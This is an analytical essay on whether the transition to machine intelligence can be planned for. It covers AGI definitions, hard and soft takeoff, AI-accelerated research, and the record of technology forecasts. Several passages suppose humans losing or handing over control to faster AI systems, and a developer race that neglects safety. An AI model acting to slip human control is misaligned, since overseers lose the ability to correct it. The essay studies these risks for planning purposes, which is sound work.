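# Can the transition to machine intelligence be planned for?

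## What the transition is and what about it is unknown

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming, medical diagnosis or scientific research. The transition to machine intelligence is the period in which such systems go from assisting people to doing most cognitive work, together with the changes in society that follow. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, connects this argument with "recursive self-improvement", a phrase now common among AI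 companies for the process in which AI builds its own more capable successors.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. Researchers have not agreed on a test for either. A review from the American policy institute RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists eight definitions of AGI in current use. Some compare the machine with a typical worker and others with the best expert in each profession. One is based on scores in ten areas of human cognition, on which GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%. Another requires only that AI change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts depend heavily on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median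 dates for machines that outperform humans at every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe a late stage of the transition in which cheap, generally intelligent machines could replace almost all human labour, including research and invention, and economic growth might rise by several orders of magnitude. They consider this future without forecasting it, by taking it as an assumption and asking what good policy would require if it were true.

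A gradual transition is one that runs over years or decades, with no single day of arrival. Writers on AI discuss this as "takeoff", the period in which AI capability rises from roughly human level to far above it. In a "hard" takeoff, one computer system or a small set of them rapidly becomes superintelligent on its own. In a "soft" takeoff, AI changes society as a whole in a continuous and distributed way. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) treats the difference as a matter of degree and suggests it is more practical to ask whether a handful of developers will control the outcome or whether governments, markets and the public will shape it along the way.

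A gradual transition may still be fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. People might also lose control during a gradual transition. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay favours the soft view, but its author still expects that humans will eventually be unable to keep up with the pace of machine thinking and will have to hand over control to something faster.

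### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events, and much confusion about dates comes from treating them as one. First, an AI system shows a capability, probably inside the company that built it. Then firms, public bodies and households start using it in ordinary products and routines. Later, productivity, employment, national security or relations between states begin to change measurably.

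The gaps between these events can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, though opening an account takes a minute and rebuilding a factory around electric motors takes years. Still, software can be distributed over existing networks, and a sufficiently capable AI system might help install itself, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the historical gaps will hold.

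An AI researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The separation also affects when policies are needed. A system that helps an attacker break into computer networks can do damage before many people use it, and well before anyone would call it AGI, so security measures have to be timed to what systems can do. Retraining programmes can wait for signs in the labour market. The public may also learn of a capability late. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, completed training runs for three models between July and October 2026 and had not released them when the outside evaluator METR described them in November.

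### Whether present methods suffice

Better definitions would remove only part of the disagreement about AI's future. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace the remaining disagreement to three disputes, over capability, diffusion (the spread of an existing capability through the economy) and takeoff. Language models drafted most of their RAND text, and researchers checked and revised it. The text usefully summarises who believes what, but it contains no new test of any position.

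The capability dispute concerns deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. Its supporters point to scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as developers add computing power. If error is proportional to *C*<sup>−a</sup>, where *C* is computing power and *a* is a positive constant, then each doubling of *C* multiplies the error by the same factor, 2<sup>−a</sup>. This pattern has held over several orders of magnitude. Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors in the scenario *AI 2027* all expect continued scaling, with incremental refinements, to lead to AGI.

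Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, thinks the current approach will not lead to machine intelligence. He argues that systems that produce text piece by piece lack a model of the world, sensory grounding and the ability to plan, and he proposes a different architecture that would learn abstract representations by observation. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, doubts deep learning more broadly. Emily Bender and her co-authors hold that pattern-matching can produce fluent language without understanding. On a stronger version of the objection, present systems could not even invent the methods that would replace them, so progress would have to wait for human insight. Training data may also run short. By one estimate, developers will exhaust the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, and nobody knows how far machine-made data can fill the gap.

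Rising test scores will not show which camp is right, because both expect scores to rise. Sarma and colleagues would instead test whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle tasks unlike anything in their training data, questions of cause and effect, and long, multi-step problems. Researchers still need better ways to distinguish real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation between familiar examples.

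Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes a recent case in mathematics. Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model, while attempting the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, with a proof that a computer can verify. A new result of this kind is evidence against the view that such systems only recombine what they have read. It is much less relevant to LeCun's complaint about the physical world, where no proof checker exists.

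### How fast capability spreads

One can expect AGI soon and still expect the economy to change slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect it to spread slowly. Regulators have to approve new uses, firms have to sort out liability and reorganise their work, and anything physical needs robots and buildings. Workers and voters may also resist. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that in past technological revolutions, power shifted towards the country that spread a technology widely through its economy, which was not always the country that pioneered it.

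Aschenbrenner and others reply that these precedents involve technologies that could not help with their own adoption. A highly capable AI system could adapt to the organisation around it, learn on the job and remove some of the obstacles itself. Firms and states that hesitated to adopt it would also fall behind their competitors.

The evidence that Sarma and colleagues collect is mixed, and all of it comes from systems that newer ones have since surpassed. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 completed more tasks and did them better when the tasks were within the model's capabilities, but did substantially worse than colleagues without it when they were not. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source programmers 19% slower, although they believed they had worked 20% faster. Danish labour-market data showed minimal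 effects up to early 2024.

Sceptics read the flat statistics as a sign of slow diffusion, but the early years of a fast-moving technology could look the same. In what economists call the productivity J-curve, firms first spend on reorganisation and training that official statistics hardly count as output, and the gains appear later. Because both sides can explain the same statistics, Sarma and colleagues doubt that the dispute will be settled gradually. We may not learn whether the barriers hold until much more capable systems arrive. Until then, the depth of use inside firms is a better indicator than the number of users, and METR's trial is a good reason to distrust what users report about their own productivity.

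### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Good's argument describes a feedback loop in which AI does part of the work of AI research, the research yields better AI, and the better AI does a larger part. Christiano expects AI to accelerate research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each step. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay supports this picture with the history of the field, in which nearly all innovations have been small. It also cites J. Storrs Hall, who pointed out that a machine improving itself into a world power would have to outpace the world economy, and would do better to specialise and trade.

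Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who follow Good, take the possibility of a rapid takeoff much more seriously. If AI could do most of AI research, years of progress might take only months or weeks, and this could happen inside one laboratory before it affected the wider economy. Others expect persistent bottlenecks. They think superintelligence could come a decade or more after AI research is fully automated, because ideas get harder to find and AI cannot easily speed up the supply of hardware and data.

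Telling these positions apart requires measuring both how much of the research AI does and whether progress speeds up as a result. The share of automated work is not enough by itself. If this year's problems are twice as hard as last year's, a laboratory that uses AI to double its effective research effort will progress no faster than before. Companies hold most of the relevant data and have their own reasons to publish or withhold it. Some forecasters worry most about a fast takeoff with slow diffusion, because outsiders would see an almost unchanged economy while AI capability advanced rapidly.

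By November 2026 outsiders had at least one measurement of this loop. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, and no company had yet shown an AI system building its successor unaided. The estimate rests on tasks that are easy to check, and readers cannot verify it because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Thezvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* treats the finding as a warning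 but concedes that, apart from a single jump, public models alone would have supported a case for an unchanged pace. The present speed-up has been roughly measured, but there is no comparable estimate of whether it will feed on itself, and the disputes over present methods and over diffusion remain open.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and three kinds of plan

A fire insurer faces ordinary risk. It does not know which houses will burn next year, but it can set a premium because long records show roughly how many will. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are. The transition to machine intelligence is uncertain in both ways. People dispute its mechanisms, and, as Sarma and colleagues point out, today's experts have no track record of predicting AGI against which to judge the odds they give.

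Whether a measure is worth taking can depend on how likely a fast takeoff is. A measure might bring a benefit of 2 if takeoff is fast and a loss of 1 if it is not. With a probability *p* of fast takeoff, its expected value is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, so it is worth taking if *p* exceeds one third. If informed people put *p* anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8, the expected value runs from −0.7 to +1.4, and the advice depends on whom one asks. Splitting the odds evenly does not resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on how many futures are listed. With two futures, fast and slow, *p* is 1/2 and the expected value is +0.5. Adding a third, in which progress stalls and the measure again loses 1, lowers *p* to 1/3 and the expected value to zero.

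A plan, in the most familiar sense, is a blueprint. The planner predicts what will happen and sets out steps to suit, as an engineer sizes a bridge for the traffic expected in twenty years. A blueprint for the transition would need a reasonably accurate forecast of capability, diffusion and takeoff together.

A robust plan does acceptably well across many futures, though it may be best in none of them. Planners don't need to agree on how likely each future is, and analysts have developed formal methods for finding such plans, including robust decision making. Defence ministries already work in a similar way. Sarma and colleagues note that they prepare for plausible and dangerous contingencies without waiting for consensus on the probabilities. However, a plan that holds up in every scenario considered may still fail in one that the planners missed.

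An adaptive plan states in advance what its makers will watch and how the plan will change in response. An observable event that sets off a change is called a trigger. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that planners revisit their assumptions if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. This approach requires less foresight from planners but depends more on the institutions around the plan, which must notice the trigger in time and still be able to act on it. Sarma and colleagues doubt that there will be time to watch and adjust if AGI arrives in the late 2020s. A trigger is also of little use to a government that cannot see the data, as Anthropic's redactions suggest.

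Blueprints, robust plans and adaptive plans can overlap. For example, a government could hold a robust set of measures in reserve and attach triggers to the expensive ones. But each kind of plan needs different evidence, and evidence too weak for a blueprint may still be good enough for a more modest plan. Which of the three is possible for the transition to machine intelligence?

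## Arguments that the transition cannot be foreseen

A blueprint for the transition would need a forecast. Several writers have argued, mostly without AI in mind, that nobody can make such a forecast. Some say we cannot foresee future discoveries, others say we cannot foresee the social effects of a technology, and others say we cannot foresee when an expected event will happen.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

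In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) the philosopher Karl Popper attacked "historicism", his name for the belief that scientific laws of history allow us to predict where society is heading. Marxism was a main target. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument of his preface, which comes down to this:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
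2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the course of history.

Popper defends the second premise by arguing that predicting a discovery in full amounts to making it. Anyone who clearly understood in 1957 how the internet would work would already have had that knowledge, so it would not have been a future discovery. Popper admitted that this falls short of a logical proof. He offered one in a later book, arguing that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. On this view, giving the forecast to a better computer does not help a society, because the computer would also have to predict its own findings.

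The first premise plainly holds for the transition to machine intelligence, which depends on research that nobody has done yet. The second is more doubtful. *Popper and the Course of History*, published in Mises Wire, argues that Popper has made it true by definition, because "future knowledge" just means what we do not know now. Similarly, students cannot know the exam answers they don't know, but that does not show that the exam contains any questions they will get wrong. The article still considers unforeseen discoveries very likely, given how many there have been. The correction therefore makes little difference to planners, since very likely surprises cause them almost as much trouble as certain ones.

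The same critic's more important point for planning is that even a sound version of the argument would show only that we cannot know all the important developments ahead, and we might still know some. Early in the twentieth century, for example, some people predicted television and knew roughly what it would do, though the knowledge needed to build a set did not yet exist.

Popper's argument therefore rules out predicting the content of discoveries, but it leaves many other predictions possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", from unconditional prophecies. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, but modern society is none of these. Popper still accepted that social scientists can predict what will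 follow under stated conditions, and he gave economic theories as an example.

Forecasters can also predict rates without knowing what larger models will be able to do. For example, if the exponent *a* in the scaling laws described earlier were 0.05, ten doublings of computing power would multiply the error by 2<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 0.71. Forecasters can similarly set bounds on when a method could be used, since nobody can use it before there are chips that can supply the computing power it needs.

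Popper held that a trend, unlike a law, can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so no prediction can rest on a trend alone. By that standard, a scaling "law" is a trend observed within one family of methods. Sarma and colleagues grade the evidence similarly. They rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and specific dates for AGI as low. These grades measure how consistent and independent each signal is, so a robust signal may still be a poor guide to the date of AGI.

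Estimating the rate of progress also requires a way to measure it. Some AI researchers object that AGI is not a coherent threshold, since one system may write expert-level code but fail at elementary physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues answer that the threshold is coherent if AGI means expert performance at every task, but they concede that progress towards it is then hard to measure. A system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% contains.

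Popper thought the unpredictable part of history was science itself. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, attributes more of the unpredictability to technology's social effects. She thinks the general claim that technology is unpredictable is exaggerated, because investment in a specific technology tends to produce the expected advances, and because some technologies, such as the combustion engine and computer hardware, have improved in small steps. Social effects are much harder to predict, as the telephone and the internet showed. Nordström writes about narrow AI in public services, where even a well-understood program can have consequences that its designers did not consider. If she is right, forecasters have a better chance of predicting what AI can do than how its use will spread, and they could be correct about the machines but badly wrong about the economy.

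Popper concluded from his argument that nobody should try to redesign a whole society according to a plan, since the planners would have to allow for knowledge they do not have. He preferred "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government pursues one specific goal at a time, looks for unintended harm and corrects it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Piecemeal engineering works only if people can still correct a mistake when they notice it. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) doubted that they usually can. He argued that while a technology is young, people could change it easily but cannot foresee its social consequences. By the time they discover the harmful ones, the technology has become so much a part of economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design and use, but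 no one could have anticipated air pollution.

The obstacles to late control are partly political. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and institutions adapt to a technology, and groups form with an interest in keeping it. Competition, long lead times and large scale also make the technology harder to change.

Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to fall behind technology. However, the dilemma can arise even when law keeps up. A legislature that kept perfect pace with the car would still have lacked the knowledge to regulate exhaust fumes in 1908, and a slow technology can become as entrenched as a fast one.

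The dilemma has a logical gap, because "early" and "late" are not the only possibilities. Knowledge of a technology's effects and the cost of correcting them both grow gradually, so there may be a period when people know enough to act and correction is still affordable. Suppose a correction costs 1 unit today and would prevent harm worth 100. If the cost doubles every year, the correction remains worthwhile for about six and a half years. If it doubles every three years, the correction remains worthwhile for about twenty. Evidence that arrives in year ten would be too late in the first case but not in the second. The force of the dilemma therefore depends on how quickly correction becomes expensive, which varies by technology and which policy can influence.

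The scope for correction also varies within AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An employer that has dismissed the people who used to do the work will find it hard to go back. Bostrom and colleagues consider outcomes as bad as human extinction, which would leave nobody to make corrections. They also describe a race in which developers become less willing to accept delays for installing and testing control methods. Competition could therefore end the period for correction well before the technology is mature.

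*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) points out that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge's dilemma far more than they engage with his work. This is unfortunate, because Collingridge did not conclude that control is hopeless. He advised decision-makers to worry less about predicting a technology's effects and more about keeping their decisions reversible and easy to correct. Following this advice still takes some foresight, because decision-makers have to know which choices will become hard to reverse, but that is easier than knowing what harm those choices will do.

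### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Published forecasts of AI influence what happens, whereas an astronomer's prediction has no effect on the eclipse. Investors, engineers and governments read the forecasts and act on them, so a forecast may come true or fail because people believed it. This effect of a forecast on its own outcome is called reflexivity.

Sarma and colleagues illustrate this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. The law began as a description of past progress, but the American semiconductor industry later used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and firms and investors planned around it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew that it would fall behind if it failed to keep pace. In AI, optimistic forecasts may attract money and talent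 and so speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. A forecast of danger might even lead people to prevent the danger, which would make the forecast appear wrong.

Reflexivity makes forecasting harder but not impossible. Suppose that AGI will arrive in 8 + 0.5*f* years if experts publicly forecast *f* years, because shorter forecasts bring in more money. A forecast of 10 years would be wrong, since AGI would arrive in 13, but a forecast of 16 would be correct. More generally, when forecasts and outcomes share the same fixed range and the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true if published. Finding it requires knowing how people will respond, and nobody has a formula for that in the case of AI. There may also be several such forecasts, in which case publishing one helps determine which outcome occurs.

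Belief in a forecast can change what people invest in, but not what is technically possible. Confidence in Moore's law could lead companies to build factories, but it could not have produced smaller transistors if they had been physically impossible. Similarly, a widely shared forecast of AGI by 2030 would influence spending on AI, but not whether LeCun is right that the present methods are inadequate.

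Reflexivity is partly useful to planners. Sarma and colleagues note that shared timelines can help people coordinate safety research and prepare regulation, much as chip firms coordinated around Moore's law. They also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories belong to the same social networks, so their errors may reinforce one another. They recommend asking how timelines would change under different policies. The answers would be conditional predictions, the kind that Popper thought possible. An official who is told only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any available action would change that chance.

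### Danzig's advice to expect failure

In *Driving in the Dark*, Danzig (2011) argued from the habits and record of the American military, whereas Popper had argued from logic. Danzig, then chairman of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advised defence planners to assume that their long-term predictions would probably be wrong and to design equipment accordingly. The work consists of ten propositions, five on why prediction fails and five on what to do about it.

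One argument is that the demand for prediction always exceeds the ability to predict. A national security adviser who is told that a country will probably build a nuclear weapon will ask when, how many it will build, how reliable they will be and what the country intends to do with them. Each successful prediction leads to a harder question, until the forecaster fails. Similarly, an official who accepts that AGI is likely will immediately want to know the year it will arrive.

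Another argument is that long-term security problems are unpredictable by nature, however good the analysts. A forecast over several decades has to be right about technology, economics, politics and warfare together. Danzig gives no figures, but if a planner had a 70% chance of being right about each of capability, diffusion and takeoff, and these were independent, the planner would be right about all three only 34% of the time. Small causes can also have large effects. Danzig suggests that a badly designed ballot paper in one Florida county, which led about 2,000 people to vote for the wrong candidate in 2000, plausibly decided the presidency and with it whether the United States invaded Iraq.

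Danzig adds that it is harder to predict when something will happen than what will happen. Europeans had discussed the possibility of a great war for decades before 1914, yet bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, because investors who knew of the danger could not tell when war would come. The difficulty of predicting timing counts much more against a plan for the transition that must be ready by a particular year than against one that only has to be ready at some point.

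Danzig thinks that preparing for a range of scenarios is good practice but will not prevent failure, because any small set of scenarios is arbitrary. He is even more critical of relying on a single scenario. During the Cold War, the Pentagon measured most of its investments against a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, on the theory that forces able to fight such a demanding war could handle anything easier. One result was a tank too heavy for most bridges in the developing world. Sarma and colleagues, by contrast, say that experience suggests plans for more challenging scenarios often work well in milder ones. Danzig's tank example is a reason to check whether this is true of each plan. Security against the theft of AI models may be useful in almost any future, but an economy organised around superintelligence arriving in two years could do badly if superintelligence took thirty.

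His five remedies all reduce how much a planner needs to foresee:

- Make decisions faster, and postpone those that can wait. Roadside bombs caused between half and four fifths of American deaths in Iraq from mid-2005 to early 2008, yet the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles that could withstand them.
- Build factories that can switch products quickly.
- Prefer adaptable equipment. The B-52 bomber, "essentially a flying box", has carried weapons and flown missions that its designers could not have imagined.
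- Build more things to last a short time, so that replacements can use newer knowledge.
- Pay for several competing approaches, and drop the ones that fail.

Danzig's discussion of biological weapons shows how such a design can work. Air sensors test for pathogens on a list, so an attacker can evade them with a modified or new organism. Danzig proposed regular blood tests for police officers and firefighters, which would reveal an unusual wave of infections whatever the cause, because an attacker must make people ill by some method. A government worried about AI could likewise watch for the harm itself, such as a sudden rise in successful break-ins to computer networks, as well as for the capabilities its experts have listed.

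Danzig is more confident than his evidence warrants. He warns that we remember Winston Churchill's correct predictions and forget the wrong ones, but he supports his own case with famous failures, such as the unforeseen collapse of the Soviet Union, without counting the predictions that came true. He does cite one large study that counted both, though it covered expert forecasts about politics and economics. He also limits his claim to forecasts over years and decades, and accepts that routine short-term predictions are generally right. If the main events of the transition are only two or three years away, ordinary forecasting may predict some of them, but that would leave little time to build anything adaptable.

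His last remedy, competition, fits AI least well. It protects a country whose weapons programmes include a wrong design, and it may do the same for AI, but it can also produce the race that Bostrom and colleagues fear, in which each developer neglects safety to be first.

### Requirements that do not depend on the mechanism

Bostrom and colleagues assume superintelligence instead of forecasting it, and list the properties that a good policy would then need. They group these properties, which they call desiderata, under efficiency, allocation, population and process.

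Bostrom and colleagues also want the list to be useful to people with different political values, so they describe how a person's priorities should shift. They start from the emphasis a person now places on some aim, such as economic equality, and ask how much emphasis the same person should place on it in the special circumstances of a transition to superintelligence. In the simplest case, socialists and libertarians should both shift by the same amount in the same direction. Bostrom and colleagues call the set of shifts a "vector field", after the mathematical picture in which every point has an arrow attached. The method fails if each ideology needs its own unrelated shift, but they argue that some of the shifts are in the same direction.

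Safety is the clearest example. If the chance that AI destroys humanity is not very small, then people with almost any values have reason to judge a policy partly by how much good safety work it would produce. They also have more reason than usual to care about international coordination, since superintelligence might make it cheap to build weapons capable of destroying humanity. Neither conclusion requires knowing when the machine will arrive or what it will be like. Popper's argument does not apply to them, because they are conditional and do not predict what will be discovered.

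The desiderata proposed by Bostrom and colleagues leave much undecided. They indicate a direction for policy, but a government setting a budget also needs an amount. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that turning the desiderata into concrete policies will take further work. The desiderata can also conflict. People who hope that superintelligence will extend their lives have a reason to want it soon, while the need for careful testing is a reason to wait. To prevent a catastrophic failure of coordination, Bostrom and colleagues suggest gradual improvements to global institutions, but they also mention development paths that would give one actor enough power to stabilise the world. A government could accept every desideratum and still not know which of these two approaches to support.

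This argument is conditional on superintelligence arriving, so doubts about whether it will arrive don't refute it, though they do affect how much to spend on preparation. A stronger objection is that some of the recommended policy directions depend on how the transition happens. More safety research looks sensible whether takeoff is hard or soft, but concentrating power in one actor might be the only workable safeguard if a single system could become superintelligent within weeks, and a needless danger if thousands of firms and governments developed AI together over decades.

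## The record of past technology forecasts and plans

A few researchers have counted how often forecasters turn out to be right, which neither Popper nor Danzig did. They take a whole list of old forecasts whose dates have passed or nearly passed and check which ones came true. In these studies, the share of long-range forecasts that came true ranges from 14% to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people were forecasting and how the researchers scored it.

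### Dates for the arrival of AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for machines with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the date by which they thought it 50% likely if they gave a probability. By 2012 the dates of 15 predictions had passed, and all 15 had failed.

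The hit rate of zero is less damning than it sounds, because predictions of later dates, such as 2050, could not yet be scored in 2012. Armstrong and Sotala therefore mainly compared the predictions with one another. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. About a third placed AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and the failed predictions followed much the same pattern. One popular explanation is that a date this far off makes the predictor's work seem relevant with little risk of embarrassment during their career.

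The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it recorded whether a person was an expert, but it recorded how the person had arrived at a prediction. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

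When Armstrong regrouped the data by profession, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. People who choose to work on AGI probably already thought it was near. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) offers a rough guess that this kind of selection could make the median predicted date about two decades earlier. It also suggests that people may be more likely to publish early dates than late ones. Surveys of a defined group of researchers avoid this publication bias, but they are still affected by who chooses to enter the field.

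### Lists of future inventions

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) assessed the list after the century had ended. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?") to "Bingo". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", which meant a good prediction that had come true.

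About 45% of the forecasts passed. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of them, so if they meant this as a probability, they were very overconfident. Muehlhauser thinks they did mean it roughly that way. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and gave them odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%, which implies that they rated the main hundred even higher. But they also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. The scoring was also strict about dates, so a forecast rated "Not Yet" counted as a miss even if the invention appeared later.

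Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Kahn and Wiener were right about cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, but wrong about human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives. Albright suggested that computers were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper by 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

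A steady trend was not enough for a good forecast, however. Forecasters also needed to know whether the trend would last and what people would want. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay pointed out that anyone who had projected the pace of change in transport, materials and medicines from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. The exception was electronics, where they would have expected too little. Automated grocery shops were technically feasible by 1998, Kay wrote, but customers did not want them.

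In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) report a much better record. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 that five sets of authors had made in the 1990s. One source was an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a tested system, a product on sale or equipment in experimental use. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright found a gap in the same direction.

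Kott and Perconti contrast their result with an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded. The two studies used very different tests. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, which for a forecast twenty years ahead means between year 14 and year 26. If the technology arrived in year 8, the forecast would fail this test but count as a complete success under Kott and Perconti's. Their 0.76 is therefore somewhat reassuring for a planner who needs to know whether a technology will eventually exist, but the 14% is more relevant to one who needs to know when.

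The 0.76 figure may also overstate the forecasters' accuracy. The judges were Army scientists, and the Army uses forecasts of this sort to justify long-term research. More seriously, Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count the technologies that nobody on their list predicted. Suppose a forecaster names ten inventions and eight appear, but so do twenty equally important ones that the forecaster did not name. The hit rate is 80%, yet the forecaster foresaw only 8 of 28 developments, or 29%. A country preparing for AI could be harmed by any of the twenty that were missed.

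Kahn and Wiener's successful forecasts were about machines that engineers already knew how to build and were making cheaper every year. Nobody in 1967 knew how to build a machine with human abilities. The failed dates in Armstrong and Sotala's database were also predictions about computing, so Kahn and Wiener's successes do not show that AI is predictable just because it runs on computers.

### Probabilities scored after 25 years

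The studies above could not properly test probabilities, because the forecasters had seldom given any. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did ask experts for probabilities. Danzig relied on Tetlock's earlier study of 284 experts, which is famous for comparing them with dart-throwing chimpanzees. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers exaggerated how badly those experts did. The experts had trouble beating well-informed outsiders and simple extrapolation, but the earlier study did not show that they did no better than chance.

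Most of those forecasts covered five years or less. In 1988 and 1997, however, Tetlock asked groups of 13 and 34 people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecast periods ended in 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues scored each answer by (*f* − *x*)<sup>2</sup>, where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. Someone who knew how often such events would occur and gave every country that probability would have scored about 0.08. On borders, specialists had no advantage. They averaged 0.097 and other forecasters 0.092, though both groups beat the score of about 0.13 that the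 same method would have produced. Errors grew with time in both subjects, but two and a half times as fast for borders.

One plausible reason for the difference is that building a bomb takes years and specialists can recognise the signs, whereas a sudden war can move a border. If so, planners can rely more on forecasts of slow, visible processes, such as the construction of power stations for data centres, than on forecasts of political crises over AI.

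The evidence is slight, though. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 counted as specialists, and three countries changed their nuclear status. The probability scale went up in steps of 0.1, so people had to round small risks, and 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as though history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. They had also chosen questions about slow-moving matters to give forecasters a reasonable chance, so their results don't automatically apply to an invention that might spread through the economy in a few years.

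### Why the record teaches so little

Luke Muehlhauser, who was studying forecasting for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, hoped to learn from old forecasts how far the foundation should trust its own. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he could learn little from them.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. Anyone can compare a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. But in 1964, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer might fit that description, or perhaps nothing in 2000 did. People dispute whether a given system is AGI because that term is vague too.

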